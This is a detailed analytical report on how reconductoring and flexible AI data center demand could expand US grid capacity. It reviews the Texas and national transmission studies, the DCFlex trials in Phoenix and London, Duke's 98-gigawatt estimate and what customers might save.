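A newer study, *Amping Up the Grid* (Kelly, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems but covers only the Texas grid. ClearPath, a group that promotes conservative, market-based energy policy, published it in August 2026. ClearPath had commissioned the consultancy Evolved Energy Research to model the network run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand.

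ReEDS treats a path between two zones as a single connection. The Texas model switches between 20 zones and the individual lines inside them, and it calculates how power divides among those lines. It also tests whether the remaining lines could carry the power if any one line failed. When it finds an overload, it compares ways of fixing it, including new wire, a new line or a power plant in a better place.

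| | National study (2024) | Texas study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | $85 billion by 2035, $180 billion by 2050 | $20 billion by 2040 |
| What the saving covers | Generation and transmission costs | Transmission investment |
| Wind and solar tax credits | Continue | Phase out from 2026 |
| New gas plants | None beyond those under construction | Allowed, with supply limits until 2030 |
| Speed of transmission building | Limited in two of four scenarios | No limit |
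| Loss of a line | Not tested | Tested |

With high growth in data centers, Texas would spend $20 billion (30 percent) less on transmission by 2040 if it reconductored existing lines as well as building new ones, and it would need 6,500 fewer miles of new line. In the model, Texas reconductors about 10,000 miles of its 55,000-mile system, mostly with composite-core wire and at the lower transmission voltages. Heat less often limits the capacity of lines at 345 kilovolts and above.

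Reconductoring was most useful where the network already had parallel paths. As the number of spare routes rose from zero to two, the share of problems for which reconductoring was the cheapest solution nearly tripled. As in the two-line example, the operator can't use the new wire's full capacity if the only alternative route can't take the extra power after a failure.

For that reason, reconductoring without building new lines eventually left the modeled grid unreliable in every scenario, and with only today's mature types of wire the grid could fail by 2030. Texas already plans a 765-kilovolt backbone to carry power across the state, and the researchers included it in all but one scenario. Without it, the model built 12 times as many lines, which were much smaller and cost nearly twice as much per gigawatt-mile.

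Kelly and colleagues acknowledge their study's weaknesses. They assumed that reconductoring costs half as much as an equivalent new line. They call this conservative, but they had no public data on the age or condition of towers, and a line with rusting towers may need a complete rebuild. They modeled heat limits but not stability, and they describe the model as a proof of concept, unsuitable for planning the real Texas grid. Even so, its assumptions are closer to current policy than those of the national study, and they found a large role for advanced conductors. The $20 billion figure can't be scaled up to the whole country, because Texas has unusually fast growth and few connections to its neighbors.

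### What could arrive by 2030

In the Texas study's high-growth case, reconductoring supplies almost 75 percent of the transmission capacity added by 2030. But the model put no limit on the speed of construction, and Kelly and colleagues say the pace doesn't reflect what is achievable. Chojkiewicz and colleagues likewise find that reconductoring provides most of the capacity added between zones before 2030, but their model allows reconductoring from a start date that is now several years past.

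Estimates of how long a project takes vary more than the commentary suggests. Millican and colleagues say "months rather than the decade-plus" needed for a new line. Arent and colleagues give several months to a year in the white paper, but a chart they take from Okullo and colleagues shows 18 to 36 months. Kelly and colleagues say under three years, and PPL expected new wire on its own congested lines to take two to three years. A project that began in early 2027 and took 18 to 36 months would finish between mid-2028 and early 2030.

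Crews usually have to take a line out of service to replace its wire, and these outages are hardest to arrange on the congested routes that most need new wire. They can sometimes do the work with the line live, or one circuit at a time when demand is low. The equipment at the ends of the line may need replacing too.

New lines take even longer. Kelly and colleagues cite North American Electric Reliability Corporation figures showing that 43 percent of the lines planned or under construction for the next ten years have already missed their original dates. Reconductoring could therefore supply a large share of the capacity the country adds by 2030, even if the total is much smaller than in the models. Reconfiguring the network could help sooner, as could power flow controllers, which take three months or more according to the white paper's chart. National Grid's experience suggests that finding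 suitable sites and getting them approved takes longer than installing the equipment.

The study estimates that $85 billion of the $180 billion would come before 2035 and the remaining $95 billion in the 15 years after that. It gives no total for 2030, when data centers will use more than a tenth of the country's electricity, according to a Berkeley Lab forecast.

For PJM, the most plausible early benefit is less congestion. Kelly and colleagues think that advanced conductors could add much-needed transmission capacity to its network, where dense population makes new lines hard to build. However, they would do little to relieve PJM's shortage of generating capacity. PJM accepted nearly all the year-round capacity on offer in July, so a stronger network would have had almost no unused capacity within the region to draw on.

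## Trials in which data centers cut their power use on request

Lower peak demand would ease PJM's shortage of power plants, and data centers are large enough to make a difference. A 100-megawatt site that cut its use by a quarter would free 25 megawatts. The trials described in the Columbia commentary are part of DCFlex, a program that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, started in 2024. It has more than 65 members, including utilities, grid operators and technology companies, according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*.

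### Using less power or changing its source

An AI data center trains models, fine-tunes them for narrower tasks, and runs them to answer requests, which is called inference. Some requests come from people waiting at a screen, while others arrive in large batches that can usually wait. Training can usually wait too. A training job saves its progress at checkpoints, so an operator can pause it and resume later from the last one.

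An operator can also keep a job running but cap the power its chips draw, which slows them. Georgia Tech's *The Potential of Data Center Energy* (2026), a summary of a review by Constance Crozier and Matthew Liska, cites an experiment in which slower chips used 40 percent less power and lost 22 percent of their performance. At that rate, a job takes 28 percent longer but uses 23 percent less electricity in total.

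With batteries or generators, the computing carries on and only the source of the power changes.

| Method | Computing at the site | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or delay training and batch jobs | Stops until later | Falls, then returns when the jobs resume |
| Cap the power of the chips | Slows down | Falls, and each job needs less in total |
| Move work to another site | Falls here and rises there | Moves to another part of the grid |
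| Cool the building in advance | No change | Moves to an earlier hour |
| Run on batteries | No change | Comes from stored power, which the site has to replace |
| Run on backup generators | No change | Comes from fuel burned on site |

A megawatt of battery power relieves the grid as much as a megawatt of paused computing, but batteries typically last only two to four hours. Generators can run longer, though most burn diesel. EPRI's *DCFlex Demonstrations* describes a May 2026 test in Texas that compared the emissions of a 2-megawatt backup generator on diesel and on treated vegetable oil.

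### The Phoenix field trial

The first DCFlex results came from an Oracle data center in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 chips by 25 percent. At 400 watts each, the chips would draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was roughly 25 kilowatts.

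Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, required the cluster to ramp down over 15 minutes to 25 percent below its average power, stay there for three hours and ramp back up over another 15 minutes. It also had to stay below its earlier level afterward, so that delayed work would not create a new peak. The researchers used grid forecasts to time the cuts to the utilities' peaks on 1 and 3 May 2025, and the cluster met the requirements on both days. These were real peaks, but early May comes well before the hottest part of the Phoenix summer. The operators also had time to prepare, because this kind of event comes with 24 hours' notice, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*.

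A third event re-enacted a California power emergency from August 2020. The software cut power by 15 percent, then by another 10 when the simulated emergency got worse. In total, the researchers ran 212 jobs in 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours.

The jobs were stand-ins for customers' work. With the software company Databricks, Colangelo and colleagues assembled four mixes of training, fine-tuning and inference from publicly available models and data. They gave each job a limit on how much it could slow down, averaged over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10, 25 or 50 percent. These limits determine how far the whole cluster can slow down. In one mix, jobs with a 50 percent limit ran on 14 of the 32 servers, jobs with a 25 percent limit on 4, and jobs that could not slow down on the other 14:

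(14 × 50% + 4 × 25% + 14 × 0%) ÷ 32 = 25%

| Mix of jobs | Servers that could not slow down | Largest average slowdown for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 19% | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, with inference fixed | 44% | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, with inference flexible | 0% | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 13% | 38% |

If a job must meet its limit within the three-hour event, the second mix can barely reach a 25 percent cut by pausing jobs. A six-hour experiment allows more flexibility because a job can run at full speed before or after the event. Power caps also help because they reduce a chip's speed by a smaller percentage than its power use. Still, a data center that mostly answers live requests would be able to cut its power use much less than one that mostly trains models.

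Every job stayed within its limit, but the cuts may still have reduced performance, because a job in the most tolerant group could do half its normal work and still pass. The researchers chose the limits with advice from industry partners, and no paying customer had agreed to them.

The 25 percent is also a cut in the chips' power, not the whole building's. The researchers measured only the chips and had no control over cooling or backup power. Berkeley Lab expects cooling and electrical losses to add 0.36 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour of computing in 2030. If cooling and losses stayed constant, a 25 percent cut in computing power would lower the site's total by only 18 percent.

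Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. Others work for EPRI and Salt River Project. Before the events began, the researchers had measured how each job responded to less power, which gave the software another advantage.

### The commentary's 10 to 40 percent

Millican and colleagues write in the Columbia commentary that the Arizona project achieved "10 to 40 percent flexibility in workload during a simulated peak event". The Phoenix paper reports a 25 percent cut in power at two real peaks and at the end of the simulated emergency.

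The range of 10 to 40 percent matches the results of a later DCFlex trial in London, which were published three months before the commentary. The two trials may have been confused, but the commentary's footnote cites a magazine article from June 2025, half a year before the London trial. Either way, 25 percent is the better figure for Phoenix.

### The pilots in North Carolina and France

The commentary also cites pilots in North Carolina and France as showing that data centers can curtail or shift computing when the grid needs it. In Lenoir, North Carolina, Google and Duke Energy are testing this with cloud computing. EPRI Journal's *Flexible Loads, Resilient Grids* (2025) describes plans to try cuts of different lengths and to develop procedures that would let Duke rely on them, but it reports no measured reduction in power use.

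Sweeney (2025), in slides for EPRI, lists the program's early French pilot, in Paris, as a test of "fault ride-through", which means staying connected during a brief voltage disturbance. This is different from cutting power use on request. The partners are the French grid operator RTE, the equipment maker Schneider Electric and the data center company Data4.

A data center that disconnects without warning can cause problems for the grid. Priddle, of the firm Black & White Engineering, describes a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia in July 2024 that disturbed the voltage several times in 82 seconds. Data centers switched to backup generators, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid at once and raising its voltage and frequency. The Paris pilot addresses this problem, but it does not test demand response.

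### Faster and longer cuts in London

The London trial was harder than the one in Phoenix. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) describes five days of tests in December 2025 on 96 newer NVIDIA chips at a site owned by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster drew 130 kilowatts. EPRI and National Grid sent 22 requests, some without notice, and Emerald AI's software had no advance information about which jobs would be running. Meters on the server racks were used to check the chips' own power readings.

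The software met all of the more than 200 power targets in those requests. In a test that imitated the sudden loss of two British power plants in 2019, the cluster cut its power use by 30 percent within 40 seconds. A 40 percent cut took about a minute. Smaller systems can react faster. *GridPilot* (2026) reports that its three-chip laboratory system reached a new power level in 97 milliseconds.

Other tests called for cuts of 10 to 40 percent lasting two to ten hours. In a ten-hour test, the most important jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance because the software delayed less important ones. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the cluster met every request when several came within one ten-hour period.

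Repeated cuts are therefore technically possible, at least over a few days. Their effect on a busy data center is less clear. Suppose that computing falls in proportion to power and that customers have booked every hour. A 25 percent cut for three hours would then delay 45 minutes of the whole cluster's work. A 40 percent cut for ten hours would delay four hours of work, and five daily cuts of that size would leave a 20-hour backlog, which a data center with no spare time could never clear. The London trial couldn't show this effect because its scheduler picked test jobs at random whenever chips became free, so nobody was waiting for the results.

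Nebius had taken the cluster out of production for the tests, according to EPRI's summary of the program, and NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* calls the high-priority work "simulated". Williams and colleagues, less precisely, describe the conditions as those of production.

### Moving requests from Virginia to Illinois

People waiting for an answer won't accept a delay of several hours, but another data center may be able to handle their requests. Williams and colleagues tested this with two Oracle clusters of 80 chips, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, each drawing about 60 kilowatts. During a winter peak in Virginia, the researchers capped the power of the Ashburn chips for three hours, after a 15-minute ramp. Software that routes requests to the faster site then sent about 10 percent of Ashburn's traffic to Chicago.

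In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds, which few people would notice. In Chicago, waiting times spiked briefly until more of the cluster's chips came into use. This trial is the best evidence so far that data centers can be flexible with urgent work, but the requests came from a testing tool, and both clusters ran the same fairly small model. Customers may not be able to move their work if their data has to stay in one place or their model runs at only one site.

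The shift also added 3.1 kilowatts to Chicago's demand. Both cities are in PJM, so moving work between them could relieve a congested line in Virginia but would do much less to reduce the capacity that PJM has to buy for the whole region. Reducing that capacity would require moving the work outside PJM or delaying it until after the peak. The receiving site also needs spare chips, which cost money while they sit idle.

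### The cost of an idle chip

An AI chip that rents for $2 an hour uses about $0.04 of electricity in that time, according to Georgia Tech. The price of electricity would have to reach 50 times its average before the savings from stopping the chip matched the lost rent. For a 400-watt chip, that is a rise from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to $5.

Slowing the chip costs less but still doesn't pay at ordinary prices. Cutting its power by 40 percent and its performance by 22 percent saves the operator 1.6 cents an hour in electricity but loses 44 cents in revenue, assuming customers pay for the work done. Electricity would have to cost about 28 times the average price for the operator to break even. Payments for demand response don't change this much, since at PJM's July price a 400-watt chip would earn about $47 a year, roughly what it rents for in a day. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric,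 an Oregon utility, told Utility Dive that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will cut back.

Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks prices could get data centers to cut their power use when the grid is strained. Energy Central's *Can Data Centers Flex Their Demand?* summarizes his argument. Electricity makes up 40 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, and in the most strained hours it can cost 10 to more than 20 times as much as usual. That would raise total operating costs to between 5 and more than 10 times their normal level, so a data center that had to pay such prices would look for ways to use less power.

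That share seems inconsistent with Georgia Tech's figures, in which electricity is 2 percent of the rent. This is probably because operating costs exclude the price of the chips, which the rent has to cover. At 20 times the average price, the chip's electricity would cost 80 cents an hour, still well under the $2 rent.

Borenstein's better argument is about the kind of work a data center would postpone. Operators fill quiet periods with training and other background tasks. If they have spare chips later, pausing such a task delays income rather than losing it, so the real cost is less than $2 an hour. Berkeley Lab's estimate that training servers run at about 80 percent of their maximum suggests there is some room to catch up. But few data centers currently pay prices that follow the wholesale market hour by hour, so most have little reason to pause work.

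### Why a faster connection is worth more

By contrast, a data center still waiting for power could gain far more than it loses by agreeing to cuts. Suppose a utility offers to connect it a year early if it cuts its power by 25 percent for 200 hours a year, a level some national studies have examined. If computing falls in proportion, each chip loses the equivalent of 50 hours' rent, or $100, a year. An extra year of operation brings in up to $17,520 per chip. Even if only a tenth of that is profit, it would cover more than 17 years of cuts.

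The industry makes much the same case. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA founded the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote flexible data centers. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) presents faster and larger grid connections as a main benefit. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric doubts that operators want to slow their computing, but told Utility Dive that they would rather run 80 percent of a data center than none.

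This incentive does not apply to data centers that already have a full connection. To get them to cut their power use, companies would have to pay them enough to cover the lost computing, or regulators would have to change the terms.

An early connection may also require deeper cuts than any of the trials achieved. In Britain, a customer with a "non-firm" connection can lose all of its power when the network is short of capacity, usually without compensation. The deepest cut in London was 40 percent. A data center would have to cover the rest with batteries or generators, or stop work. According to Latitude Media, EPRI hoped to find at least two sites where it could combine flexible computing, cooling and backup power, so that a site could disconnect from the grid entirely and keep computing.

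Utilities and data centers also disagree about who should control the power cuts. Silicon Valley Power, the utility in Santa Clara, California, is preparing a pilot with Emerald AI at an NVIDIA data center. Chris Karwick, its chief operating officer, told Utility Dive that for any data center wanting a faster connection, it is "non-negotiable" that the utility control the breaker that can cut off its power. Anuja Ratnayake, who leads DCFlex, said that data centers find this very hard to accept because a sudden loss of power could damage expensive equipment. The utility's concern is also reasonable, since customers in voluntary programs have not always made the cuts they promised.

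### From 130 kilowatts to 96 megawatts

In another 2026 trial, an Oregon data center cut its power use by 20 percent in response to signals from Portland General Electric during simulated weather emergencies. Like the larger trials in Phoenix and London, it shows that the software can follow a utility's instructions, but none of them shows how a site that draws hundreds of megawatts would respond.

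The closest thing to such a test is Aurora, a 96-megawatt data center in Manassas, Virginia. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) called it the first commercial rollout of software that adjusts a data center's power use in real time. When its partners announced it in October 2025, they expected to open it in the first half of 2026 (S&P Global, 2025). By mid-2026, the opening was planned for late that year.

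Aurora is about 740 times the size of the London cluster. At that scale, operators have to coordinate cooling and electrical equipment with thousands of chips, because a fast change in computing also changes how much heat the building has to remove. In February 2026, EPRI added six sites to the DCFlex program, including one in Texas that will control computing and cooling together.

Aurora's designers also planned for flexibility from the start. Utility Dive cites modeling by Boston University researchers in which AI data centers could vary their power by 18 to 55 percent of the average and still meet their customers' requirements. A good result at Aurora would support that estimate for new buildings, but it would be weaker evidence about the data centers that already contribute to PJM's peak, many of which have older equipment and contracts that promise customers uninterrupted service.

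## How much new demand the grid could absorb if data centers were flexible

A data center that cuts its power use when demand is near its peak can connect to a grid that has no spare capacity at those times, because much of the grid's capacity is idle for the rest of the year. The number of such data centers a grid could absorb depends on how often demand comes close to the peak.

### The load duration curve

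A load duration curve ranks the hours of a year from the highest demand to the lowest. It usually drops steeply at first and then flattens, because a few very hot or very cold hours set the peak.

Take a grid that can serve 1,000 megawatts and already reaches that limit at its peak. A company wants to add a data center that runs at constant power. In any hour when the total would exceed the limit, the data center has to reduce its use by the excess:

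cut = existing demand + data center demand − 1,000 megawatts

| Hours in the year | Existing demand (megawatts) | Cut by a 100-megawatt data center | Cut by a 200-megawatt data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 40 | 960 | 60 | 160 |
| 150 | 920 | 20 | 120 |
| 600 | 850 | 0 | 50 |
| 7,960 | 800 or less | 0 | 0 |

The smaller data center cuts back for 200 hours a year and gives up 0.7 percent of the electricity it could use, while the larger one cuts back for 800 hours and gives up 3.2 percent. Doubling the size makes the total energy lost almost nine times as large, because the larger data center reaches the flatter part of the curve. Both have to stop drawing power entirely during the ten peak hours.

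### Duke University's 98 gigawatts

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much new demand the U.S. grid could absorb if data centers were flexible. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the grid. Together they serve about 95 percent of the country's summer peak. Average demand was only 53 percent of the peak in a typical region.

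For each region, the researchers set the limits at the highest summer demand and highest winter demand in the nine years. They then added a constant new load, calculated how much of it would have to be cut each year to stay within those limits, and averaged the results. They adjusted the size of the load until the average cut equaled a chosen share of the energy the load could use.

| Share of annual energy cut | New load that fits, 22 regions (gigawatts) | New load that fits in PJM (gigawatts) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
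|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 13.3 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 17.8 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 23.6 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | – | 1,848 | 4.5 |

The 98 gigawatts in the second row became the study's best-known result. It is slightly more than the roughly 90 gigawatts of data center demand that utilities forecast for 2030. Berkeley Lab's *2025 Large Load Literature Review* (Frick and Srinivasan, 2025) includes that forecast and an estimate by Grid Strategies that the forecast is about 25 gigawatts too high.

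The 0.5 percent is a share of energy. In the study, the data centers cut back in 177 hours, by about a quarter on average. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie incorrectly described the figure as curtailment for 0.5 percent of the year, which would be about 44 hours.

In 22 of the 177 hours, the data centers would have to give up more than half of their power. In the hour of a region's record demand, they would have to give up all of it, because existing demand had already reached the limit. The deepest cut in EPRI's London trial was 40 percent. Norris and colleagues also count on-site generation and moving work elsewhere as flexibility, and most data centers would probably need one or the other for the worst hours.

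The cuts also vary from year to year, which the averages don't show. Because the limit is the highest demand in nine years, most of the cuts fall in years with extreme weather, and a data center would have to be ready for such a year.

### Full lines, broken plants and shared heat waves

Norris and colleagues call their result a "first-order" estimate and say it isn't an accurate measure of how much load the system can take. Most importantly, it leaves out the transmission network. A region can have plenty of spare generating capacity while the line to a particular data center is full, in which case the utility has to upgrade the line or the data center has to cut back more often.

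Some evidence suggests that the extra cuts would be manageable. Canary Media reported on an analysis of six possible sites in PJM, each for a 500-megawatt data center. Two had no transmission constraints. At the other four, the data center would have to cut a significant part of its demand, or cover it with its own generators and batteries, for less than 35 hours a year. Six sites can't represent all of PJM, though, and these hours may be in addition to those when the region is short of power plants. Grid-enhancing technologies could reduce the number of hours at some sites.

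A grid can also run short on a day of moderate demand if enough power plants break down, or in the evening when solar output drops. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that the riskiest hours are moving away from the peak as wind and solar grow. They also point out that they left out the reserve that grid operators hold above the peak, an omission that would make their estimate too low. This only partly answers the problem, because the reserve exists to cover breakdowns and can't serve new demand at the same time. A flexible data center can cut its use during an outage as well as during a peak, which is a better answer, though it would add to the total hours of cuts.

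The national figure also adds up regional figures, although regions sometimes rely on each other for power. A region may have met its past record demand partly with imports, and in a heat wave that covers several states, its neighbors may have no power to spare. Moving computing to another region also helps less on such a day. Data centers need the most cooling in hot weather, but the study assumes constant power use all year.

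The regions don't all peak together. If data centers cut their energy use by 1 percent, 92 percent of the cuts in California come in winter, while 92 percent of those at Arizona Public Service come in summer. The California result is probably too cautious because it depends on the study's separate, lower limit for winter, even though many of the plants that serve the state's summer peak could also run then.

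### Many data centers, one gap under the peak

Each data center that connects leaves less room for the next. If the first 76 gigawatts of new demand cut its energy use by no more than 0.25 percent, the next 22 gigawatts would have to cut its use by about 1.4 percent, bringing the total to 98 gigawatts. The next 28 gigawatts would have to cut about 2.8 percent, and the 89 after that almost 11 percent. If a utility offers every applicant the same terms as the first, it will promise the same spare capacity several times.

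Costs rise in the same way. Evolved Energy Research found in its own modeling that the first flexible data centers on a grid with steep peaks can use equipment that is cheap to buy but expensive to run, such as emergency diesel generators, because they need it for only a few hours a year. As more data centers join, they have to invest in more expensive sources that can run for longer.

In PJM, data centers already in the forecasts may use up much of this room. Their forecast demand grew by 13.5 gigawatts between the auctions for 2025/26 and 2028/29, about three-quarters of the 17.8 gigawatts of room that Norris and colleagues found there. PJM plans to serve those data centers at all hours and doesn't have enough capacity to do it. The estimate by Norris and colleagues is therefore more useful for judging how much of that shortage flexible contracts could prevent than for judging how many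 more data centers PJM could add.

Norris and colleagues write that flexible demand would let utilities connect customers sooner and concentrate on the most valuable projects, but that the country will still need new peaking plants and a larger grid.

### What happens if data centers don't cut back

The calculations assume that every data center does what it promised, which PJM's market monitor doubts. According to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction*, the monitor modeled 20 gigawatts of new data centers in PJM. If all of them took part in demand response, they would still add $396 million a year to other customers' capacity costs. If a tenth of them opted out, the added cost would be $5.48 billion.

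The jump is large because the monitor assumes that a shortfall of 2 gigawatts would push the capacity market into scarcity pricing. As long as PJM's price is at its cap, data centers that failed to cut their power use as promised would harm reliability more than they would raise bills. The concern about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because PJM can ask a customer to use less power but can't physically disconnect it.

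In Texas, ERCOT can send instructions to individual large customers, measure their response and penalize them if they don't comply. Arushi Sharma Frank, an adviser to Emerald AI, told Latitude Media that PJM needs something similar and called the monitor's criticism of PJM's current rules appropriate. By 2023, customers had signed up more than 750 megawatts of computing load for this kind of control by ERCOT, according to Norris and colleagues. One cryptocurrency company sometimes cut its use by 95 percent, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining Bitcoin. An AI company loses far more than a miner by stopping, so the miners' record is weak evidence of what AI data centers would accept.

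*How DOE’s Proposed Large Load Interconnection Process Could Unlock the Benefits*, from Duke's Nicholas Institute, also addresses enforcement. It argues that flexibility should be a transaction with terms clear to both the data center and the grid operator. This would help planners, as long as the contract also lets the operator cut off a customer that doesn't comply.

### ICF's estimate for PJM

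More recently, Muthiah and Parmar (2026) estimated in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that PJM would need about 80 hours of curtailment in a typical year and 300 to 400 hours in extreme conditions, which gives an idea of how much those terms would have to cover. Both work for the consultancy ICF, which promotes its analysis to developers, investors and utility planners. Their piece is an opinion article in Utility Dive, so it deserves less weight than a study with published methods. Like the Duke study, it doesn't count local transmission limits.

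The gap between 80 and 400 hours matters for contracts because data centers want to know the most hours they could be curtailed. Muthiah and Parmar describe a dispute over whether to cap those hours. A cap of 100 hours would be enough in a typical year, but it would run out in an extreme one, when the grid needs the cuts most.

Muthiah and Parmar present flexibility as an alternative to a data center supplying its own power. The number of hours has a large effect on which is cheaper. In Kahrl and Frick (2026), in *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report, one worked example has a power plant that costs $150 a year per kilowatt, before fuel. An AI chip that rents for $2 an hour and draws 400 watts earns $5 per kilowatt-hour. If cuts average a quarter of a data center's power, as in the Duke study, the lost rent looks like this:

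| Hours with a cut | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | Lost rent per kilowatt of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | $100 |
| 120 | 30 | $150 |
| 400 | 100 | $500 |

By this rough measure, pausing computing costs less than owning a plant in a typical year and much more in an extreme one. The comparison changes if the data center can catch up on the work later or already has backup generators it may legally run. An on-site plant can also supply power all year, which makes it more attractive where the grid connection is years away.

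### Berkeley Lab's "Speed to Power"

Berkeley Lab's *Speed to Power* is about connecting large customers faster. It is another possible source of the mistaken attribution because the lab published it in June 2026, the same month as the Columbia commentary and the lab's own forecast of data center demand. Berkeley Lab's *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026) announced the report on 11 June. The report describes 41 potential solutions, which Kahrl and Frick stress are not recommendations. The U.S. Department of Energy paid for the work.

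The solutions fall into five areas. Better load forecasting would keep utilities from planning for projects that never arrive. PJM, for instance, halves the forecast for more distant projects that haven't shown enough progress. Changes to interconnection, the process of studying and connecting a new customer, include clearer steps and several kinds of flexible service. In utility procurement, the main idea is to buy equipment early, as Colorado has allowed Xcel Energy to do with up to $200 million of transformers and circuit breakers. Changes to markets and operations would let large customers respond to prices minute by minute and help keep the grid stable. The last area, cost allocation and ratemaking, is included because disputes over who pays can also delay a project.

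None of the 41 is a grid-enhancing technology. Flexibility appears in three of the areas, with very uneven evidence:

| Option | What the customer accepts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional connection | Cuts until the utility finishes its upgrades | The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central US, proposed this with a move to full service within five years |
| Surplus connection | No increase in the site's maximum draw from the grid | No known example for large customers |
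| "As available" connection | Cuts with no limit on their number or length | Little precedent; PJM proposed something similar, but not everyone supported it |
| Flexible connection to local lines | A limit that stays fixed for a season or changes by the hour | California utilities set fixed limits; hourly limits have mainly been for charging electric cars |
| Real-time bidding and non-firm transmission | Less power when prices are high or lines are full | Both would need major rule changes, and demand for non-firm transmission is uncertain |
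| Interruptible tariff | Interruptions, usually up to a yearly maximum | In use at several utilities |

The interruptible tariffs are the most established. Entergy Arkansas requires cryptocurrency miners to take one. A miner that accepts up to ten interruptions a year, each of up to four hours, pays a demand charge of $11.64 per kilowatt for the interruptible part of its load instead of $16.96. That maximum of 40 hours a year is half of what ICF expects PJM to need in a typical year.

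An "as available" connection comes closest to what Norris and colleagues modeled. Planners don't secure capacity for a customer with this kind of connection. In ordinary demand response, they secure enough for the customer's full demand and then pay the customer to use less. In Kahrl and Frick's example, the operator has 1,400 megawatts of supply and keeps 100 in reserve. Ordinary customers use 1,000 megawatts, so flexible customers that want 500 get only 300.

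The time a flexible connection saves depends on what the customer would otherwise wait for. American Transmission Company, a transmission owner in the upper Midwest, expects its studies to take 6 to 18 months and construction that requires a line extension to take another 18 to 60 months. A customer that accepts temporary cuts could use part of its power during those years. Kahrl and Frick don't measure how much time any of the options has saved, and note that utilities publish little about how long connections take.

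### Why room for more demand doesn't mean lower prices

The Duke study is about whether the grid could serve new customers, not what the power would cost. Data centers drawing 98 gigawatts all year, less a 0.5 percent cut, would use about 854 terawatt-hours, more than a fifth of the electricity Americans bought in 2025. Generating that much could raise wholesale prices in ordinary hours too, and reducing use at the peak would do little to prevent that.

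The savings would come from utilities building fewer plants and wires. The Nicholas Institute at Duke says a later study found that flexible data centers could significantly reduce the new generating capacity needed over the next five to ten years.

The table below extends one of Kahrl and Frick's examples to show how much of the saving might reach other customers. A utility has a peak of 5,000 megawatts and transmission costs of $300 million a year. A new 500-megawatt data center requires upgrades that cost another $20 million a year. The first two rows are Kahrl and Frick's, and the others show what would happen if the data center were flexible enough to avoid the upgrades.

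| Case | Existing customers' charge (dollars per kilowatt per month) |
|---|---|
| No data center | 5.00 |
| Data center needs upgrades and pays the average charge | 4.85 |
| No upgrades, and it pays the average charge | 4.55 |
| No upgrades, and it pays half the charge | 4.76 |
| No upgrades, and it pays nothing | 5.00 |

A flexible data center that pays its full share saves other customers three times as much as one that needs grid upgrades. But data centers will expect something in return for accepting power cuts. If they get a large discount as well as a faster connection, other customers may gain very little.

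Flexibility can also protect customers from demand that doesn't last. In another of Kahrl and Frick's examples, a utility builds a 600-megawatt plant for a data center that grows slowly and later needs less power than expected. The agreed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour looks well above the cost of 4.6 cents, yet over 20 years the data center pays about $20 million too little in today's money. A utility that starts with a flexible connection can see how much power a data center uses before building a plant.

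## What customers could save

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, like the one in the PJM capacity example, saves $9 a month for every cent cut from the price of a kilowatt-hour. Few of the published estimates are expressed this way. The congestion figures are national totals from *Transmission Congestion for 2024* (Shreve, Selker and colleagues, 2025), the full report behind Grid Strategies' $12 billion figure. The most detailed estimate for flexible demand comes from *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a Brattle Group study of a hypothetical utility. The Columbia commentary has only two household figures, both projections of what data center contracts will bring in.

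| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Cents per kilowatt-hour | Dollars a month | Measured or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL's sensors | $64 million less congestion, spread over all PJM sales | One year | 0.01 | 0.07 | Measured by PPL, before and after |
| Half of US congestion removed (Shreve and colleagues) | What GETs might achieve at best | 2024 costs | 0.15 | 1.40 | Projected |
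| Advanced conductors (Chojkiewicz and colleagues) | $180 billion, spread over 25 years | To 2050 | 0.2 | 1.60 | Projected |
| All US congestion removed (Shreve and colleagues) | Rough ceiling | 2024 costs | 0.3 | 2.80 | Calculated from estimated costs |
| Better use of the grid, nationally (Hledik and colleagues) | $11–17 billion a year | By 2030 | 0.3–0.4 | 2.50–3.80 | Projected |
| Better use of the grid, model utility (Hledik and colleagues) | Rates 3.4% lower | No date | 0.5 | 4.30 | Projected |
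| NIPSCO, Indiana | Data center contracts | By 2032 | 0.8–1.0 | 7–9 | Projected |
| DTE, Michigan | Data center contracts, up to 8% | No date | Up to 1.4 | Up to 12.50 | Projected |

The national conversions assume sales of 4,000 terawatt-hours a year and the same saving per kilowatt-hour for every customer. The DTE row uses the national average household price of 17.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The savings in different rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

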